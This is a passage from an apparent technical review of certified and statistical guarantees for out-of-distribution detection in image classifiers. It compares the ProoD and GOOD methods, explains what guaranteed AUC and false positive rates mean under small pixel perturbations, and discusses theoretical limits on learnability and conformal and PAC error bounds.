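Restricted ImageNet has photographs of realistic size but only nine classes. Later work does not seem to have extended these certificates to the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

ProoD's detector needs only one bound, so the number of classes is not itself an obstacle. But a small certified network would have to separate a thousand kinds of object from everything else, which is probably much harder than separating nine groups of animals. Suitable training outliers would also be harder to find, because using all of ImageNet for the classes would leave none of its pictures as outliers.

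The underlying tool has not changed much either. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Franco and colleagues warn that its bounds grow so wide in larger models that they become unusable.

Smoothing has been applied to full ImageNet, but to certify labels rather than low confidence on outliers. By default, the experiments in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* use 2,000 noisy copies of each image, 50 for the prediction and 1,950 for the certificate. The paper's method replaces the 1,950 with a single pass, so each image needs 51 passes, but it certifies fewer correct labels than full sampling. A similar reduction might make smoothing certificates for outliers more practical, but they would still apply only to the smoothed classifier and to l2 balls.

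Other detectors run on full ImageNet but have no certificates. Stoica and colleagues applied ROSS to a ResNet-50 and measured an average AUC of 84.2% on unaltered outliers, ranging from 71.7% on the hardest set to 91.3% on the easiest. They tested its resistance to attacks only on the CIFAR sets. Detectors with no defence fail under attack at this scale too. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), a gradient attack left four of them on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with AUCs of about 0.1% to 0.2%.

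## Do the guarantees hold on realistic novel inputs?

A certificate always holds for the photograph it was computed for, but no theorem guarantees that the limits on confidence will be low for a new kind of outlier. Researchers can only compute certificates for outliers they have already collected and check how low the limits are. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore describe their guarantees as applying to individual data points, not to whole distributions.

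An operator can't check the relevant certificate either. If someone alters a photograph before submitting it, the relevant certificate covers the ball around the original, which the operator never sees. Trust in the guarantee therefore depends on how often certificates were low for the outliers in the tests.

### From training outliers to new ones

Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD's certified detector using one collection of outliers, then tested it on new images from that collection and on other kinds of images. The radius was 0.01 throughout.

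| Training set | Test outliers | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages (source of the training outliers) | 99.8% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.9% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cropped scenes | 99.2% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages (source of the training outliers) | 99.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Other ImageNet pictures (source of the training outliers) | 98.6% | 50.1% |
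| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The guarantees carry over to new photographs better than ordinary detection does. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the ordinary AUC falls by 23 points from OpenImages to CIFAR-10, while the guaranteed AUC falls by about one. This is likely because the large classifier learns features specific to OpenImages, while the small detector relies on coarser differences that other collections share. The guarantees are moderate or weak even on the source of the training outliers, so their weakness is not mainly due to unfamiliar pictures. Flowers are the hardest of the three new sets for Restricted ImageNet, and Meinke and colleagues point out that the known classes include insects photographed on flowers.

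### Handwritten letters

The transfer can fail badly for digit classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained GOOD on MNIST digits, with photographs from Tiny Images as outliers and a radius of 0.3, then tested it on several other kinds of images.

| Test outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images (source of the training outliers) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
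| Printed letters | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| Hand-drawn characters from 20 alphabets | 98.6% | 50.7% | 1.8% |

GOOD was trained without letters but separated unaltered handwritten letters from digits almost perfectly. Its mean confidence on the letters was 27.1%, compared with 75.0% for ACET, 87.9% for outlier exposure and 91.5% for a plain network. But the certified upper limits on its confidence for the same letters averaged 99.2%, so almost none of that advantage is guaranteed if an attacker can change the pixels.

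Attacks also lower the AUC in practice, to 53.8%, so the true worst case is between 3.3% and 53.8%. A change of 0.3 is enough to draw a faint grey stroke on a black background, so some of the altered letters may look slightly more like digits.

The guaranteed AUC is 99.3% for printed letters but only 3.3% for handwritten ones, although neither are digits. The guarantee seems to depend on whether the image is drawn in the same style as the training digits. Confidence on individual letters is also hard to predict by eye. GOOD's confidence was highest on "i" and "l", which often look like a 1, and surprisingly high on "y", but generally low on "o", which people often can't tell from a 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the network uses different features than people do.

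### What a guaranteed AUC of 46% means

Papers on these methods call a guaranteed AUC "non-trivial" if it is above 0%, the score a classifier with constant confidence gets when ties receive no credit.

However, a guaranteed AUC above zero is easy to achieve. Suppose a detector scores each image by its average brightness, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 for ordinary images and outliers alike. The score cannot distinguish the two, so its AUC is 50%. Changing every pixel by up to 0.01 can raise the average by at most 0.01, so the guaranteed AUC is still 47%. That is slightly higher than ProoD's 46.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

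The brightness score does well because it changes little when an image changes slightly. If a score varied randomly from image to image, and an attacker could choose among 99 versions of each outlier, the ordinary image would rank above the outlier in only one pair out of a hundred.

A guaranteed AUC of 50% or less therefore means little without the ordinary AUC. ProoD's result is useful because the same model has an ordinary AUC of 89.8%. A guaranteed AUC above 50% is informative by itself, since the ordinary AUC is at least as high and an uninformative score can't exceed 50%. ProoD's guaranteed AUC is above 50% on flowers, aircraft and cars, but not on the two CIFAR sets against each other.

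### A fair AUC with a useless threshold

The guarantees are much worse with a single threshold, which an operator needs. An invented example with 100 ordinary images and 100 outliers shows how this can happen.

| Images | Number | Confidence | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ordinary images | 60 | 99% | – |
| Unclear ordinary images | 40 | 50% | – |
| Outliers | 100 | 20% | 90% |

Without an attack, every ordinary image scores higher than every outlier, so the AUC is 100%. If each outlier is scored at its certified limit instead, the 60 clear images still score higher than every outlier but the other 40 score lower than all of them, so the guaranteed AUC is 60%. To accept 95 ordinary images, the threshold can't be higher than 50%. Every outlier's limit is above that, so the guaranteed false positive rate is 100%.

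A confidence threshold just above 90% would provably reject every outlier, but also 40% of the ordinary images. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including this one, while the false positive rate at 95% uses only the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. The guaranteed false positive rate can therefore be 100% even when the guaranteed AUC is as high as 95%.

These are the false positive rates that Meinke and colleagues measured for ProoD and for its detector alone.

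| Training set | Outliers | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, guaranteed | Detector, no attack | Detector, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5% | 100.0% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.5% | 100.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% |
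| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.0% | 100.0% | 51.7% | 63.7% |

In all twelve of the main tests of ProoD, attacks pushed at least 98.7% of the outliers past the threshold, so loose bounds don't explain its poor results. It is less clear whether they explain the results for the 80% version of GOOD on CIFAR-10. Its guaranteed rate was also 100% on every outlier set, but attacks pushed only 24.7% of the classroom pictures and 48.8% of the house numbers past the threshold.

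Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can give non-trivial bounds on this rate, with their own detector as the only partial exception. On Restricted ImageNet, it provably rejects about a third of the flowers, aircraft and cars while accepting 95% of the animals. However, it also accepts more than half of the unaltered non-animal images.

An operator could apply both tests and reject any image that fails either. At most 18.5% of unaltered flower images and at most 65.2% of attacked ones would pass both tests. Each test rejects 5% of animal images, so together they would reject at most 10%.

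### Larger changes to the pixels

ProoD's guarantees weaken gradually as the radius grows from the 0.01 used in training to 8/255. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the guaranteed AUC fell by six to eight points on each of the four main outlier sets. It fell further for Restricted ImageNet, from 67.4% to 57.0% on aircraft and from 52.7% to 31.6% on smooth noise. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-10 fell from 17.3% to 13.7%.

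Methods without certificates lost far more. The ATOM model for CIFAR-100 had withstood attacks of size 0.01 fairly well, with an adversarial AUC of 50.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures, but it dropped to 10.4% under larger attacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tripled the radius for CIFAR-10 classifiers to 0.03. On CIFAR-100 pictures, ACET's adversarial AUC fell from 74.5% to 34.5%, while the 80% version of GOOD fell from 48.2% to 36.0% and ended slightly ahead.

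For the digit classifiers, increasing the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced GOOD's guaranteed AUC from 78.0% to 48.8% on pictures of clothing, and from 3.3% to 0.8% on handwritten letters.

### What lies outside the ball

Eight brightness steps are still a small change. If a scene becomes 10% brighter, a pixel with the value 0.8 changes by 0.08, more than twice the larger radius. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, a pixel on the edge between dark fur and bright sky may change by 0.8. A second photograph of the same chimpanzee is therefore almost certainly outside the ball around the first, and a photograph of another animal certainly is.

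Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, illustrate the difficulty of recognising traffic signs and signals with three pictures: a red light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel turns green, a speed sign with an altered digit, and an unusual but genuine sign from Alaska. The first two are attacks, but both involve pixel changes far larger than 0.01. The third is an ordinary photograph, and no perturbation ball around a familiar sign would include it.

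Certificates also could not cover the whole space of images. A ball of radius 0.01 spans at most 0.02 of the range of each pixel value, so filling the space of small colour photographs with 3,072 values would take at least 10^5219 balls. Nearly all of that space is noise, but the part that contains recognisable pictures is still far too large to check.

Meinke and colleagues considered a stricter definition of worst-case AUC, in which the attacker may pick the worst outlier from the whole collection instead of the worst point near each outlier. They rejected it because a single outlier with high confidence would bring the AUC close to zero. Their choice is sensible for comparing methods, but a classifier with a good guaranteed AUC can still fail completely on some outliers.

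### The choice of training outliers

Meinke and colleagues list among ProoD's limitations that it needs suitable training outliers. They trained detectors of the same design on two collections of outliers, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters. The table shows the guaranteed AUC of the detector alone, since the bias shift doesn't affect that AUC.

| Training set | Test outliers | Trained on OpenImages | Trained on Tiny Images |
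|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 49.7% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 66.9% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 26.4% | 63.8% |

On photographs, the two collections give similar guarantees, except on house numbers for the CIFAR-100 detector. On smooth noise, they differ by 22 points in one case and 37 in the other. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, because the standard deviation on smooth noise was 4.3 points over five CIFAR-10 runs with Tiny Images. Neither collection was chosen with noise in mind, and the training loss does not indicate which one will protect against it.

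### Can a detector learn to recognise unseen outliers?

Better training outliers might improve the figures, but there are limits to what any training can achieve. Fang and colleagues studied these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Their framework describes a situation D by the distribution of ordinary inputs, the distribution of outliers, and the proportion of each. The learning algorithm A sees only a sample S of n ordinary inputs. If $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of a detector h in situation D, detection is learnable when a single algorithm satisfies

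$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D,$$

where ε(n) tends to 0 as the sample grows. The algorithm must therefore approach the best possible detector in every situation under consideration, without seeing any outliers.

This is impossible if ordinary inputs and outliers may overlap freely. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are outliers. In one case the outliers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and in another between 0.5 and 1. The best detector for each case rejects the half of the range that contains the outliers and is wrong 25% of the time. But the training data are the same in both cases, no matter how much is collected, so the algorithm has to use the same rule in both. Whatever region it rejects, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong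 at least half the time.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap. In such cases, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, too many for the result to be reassuring in practice. Their more encouraging results concern outliers whose content and style clearly differ from those of ordinary images. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work universally.

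Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the theory had been too pessimistic, although their first result is slightly more pessimistic. Fang and colleagues' definition requires one sample size that works for every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri let the required size depend on the situation and prove that a lack of overlap is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

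Detection becomes learnable under their weaker definition if ordinary inputs and outliers are separated by a known minimum gap τ. Their procedure accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example. No outlier can be that close, so the rule never accepts one, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the ordinary region. If that region also has a limited diameter, one sample size is enough for all situations. Assuming smooth probability densities can replace the assumption of a gap.

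With photographs, such a rule would need an enormous number of examples. A new picture of a dog is rarely close, pixel by pixel, to any earlier one, so with a small τ the rule would reject almost everything. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because the standard test sets have convenient properties and contain average cases rather than worst cases.

GOOD and ProoD are also trained on outliers, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. But for outliers unlike anything in the training collection, the two methods are in much the same position as an algorithm trained without any.

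Any detector that reduces an image to one number, as confidence does, has a further limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if many different images share the same score, several different distributions of images produce the same distribution of scores, so no test based on the score can tell them apart. This is a weaker result than a proof that outliers go undetected, because the distributions need only differ in which images occur at a given score. One could have more dogs and fewer cats than another without containing any outliers.

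### Guarantees about error rates

Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on a detector's error rate, which certificates don't do. Conformal methods limit the rate of false alarms, which are rejections of ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector compares a new image with 99 ordinary images that weren't used in training, and rejects it if its confidence is among the five lowest of the 100. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any position in the ranking, so the chance of rejecting it is 5%. This holds for any network and any score. The guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers pass, since a detector that assigned scores at random would also meet it.

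The guarantee also fails when ordinary inputs change over time. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tested 96 combinations of data and models, including text encoders and general-purpose foundation models. Thresholds calibrated on training data for a 10% false alarm rate produced an average rate of 19.4% on test data. Calibrating on held-out test data brought the rate back to 10.0%, but to do the same, an operator would need to know which incoming inputs are ordinary.

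Unlabelled data can't fully solve this problem, because a change in the ordinary inputs may look exactly like the arrival of outliers. Suppose 5% of incoming inputs are outliers that look just like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs. Together, these two groups make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the stream. The same mixture could also arise if every input were ordinary but the stream had drifted. A rule that keeps false alarms at 10% in that second case can reject at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unusual inputs. Because it can't distinguish the two cases, it also catches at most 69% of the outliers in the first. Balachandran proves this limit on detection in general and proposes a calibration method that comes close to it. The method kept false alarms within the allowed rate in all 1,695 tests affected by drift, and its median detection rate was 67% of what calibration with labels would have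 achieved.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) bounds the share of outliers that a detector misses, which is the more dangerous error. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), so the bound holds with high probability. The method needs a clean set of ordinary inputs, an unlabelled set that also contains outliers, and a known upper limit on the share of outliers in the unlabelled set.

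An upper limit on the share of outliers in the mixed set is enough to work out the minimum fraction of them that a threshold catches. Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of the clean set and 13% of the mixed set, and at most 10% of the mixed set are outliers. If exactly 10% are outliers, the ordinary inputs account for 0.9 × 5% = 4.5 points of the 13%. The remaining 8.5 points must be outliers, so the threshold catches 85% of them. If there are fewer outliers, it must catch a larger fraction. A real guarantee also has to allow for sampling error.

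The bound applies only to outliers like those in the mixed set. It can cover new objects, viewpoints and lighting if the mixed set includes them, but it doesn't cover kinds of outliers that first appear later or outliers that an attacker has altered.

Researchers are also combining certificates with statistical guarantees to reduce the compute needed for larger models. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, which is aimed at vision transformers and language models, proposes a shortcut for randomised smoothing that relies on a low-compute test calibrated on ordinary inputs. In its ImageNet experiment with a ResNet, the method was set to approve a label changed by an attack for at most 5% of inputs on average, and the measured rate was 2.29%. The limit doesn't apply to each input or class separately. It also assumes that the input, before any attack, comes from the same distribution as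 the calibration data, so it doesn't cover outliers.
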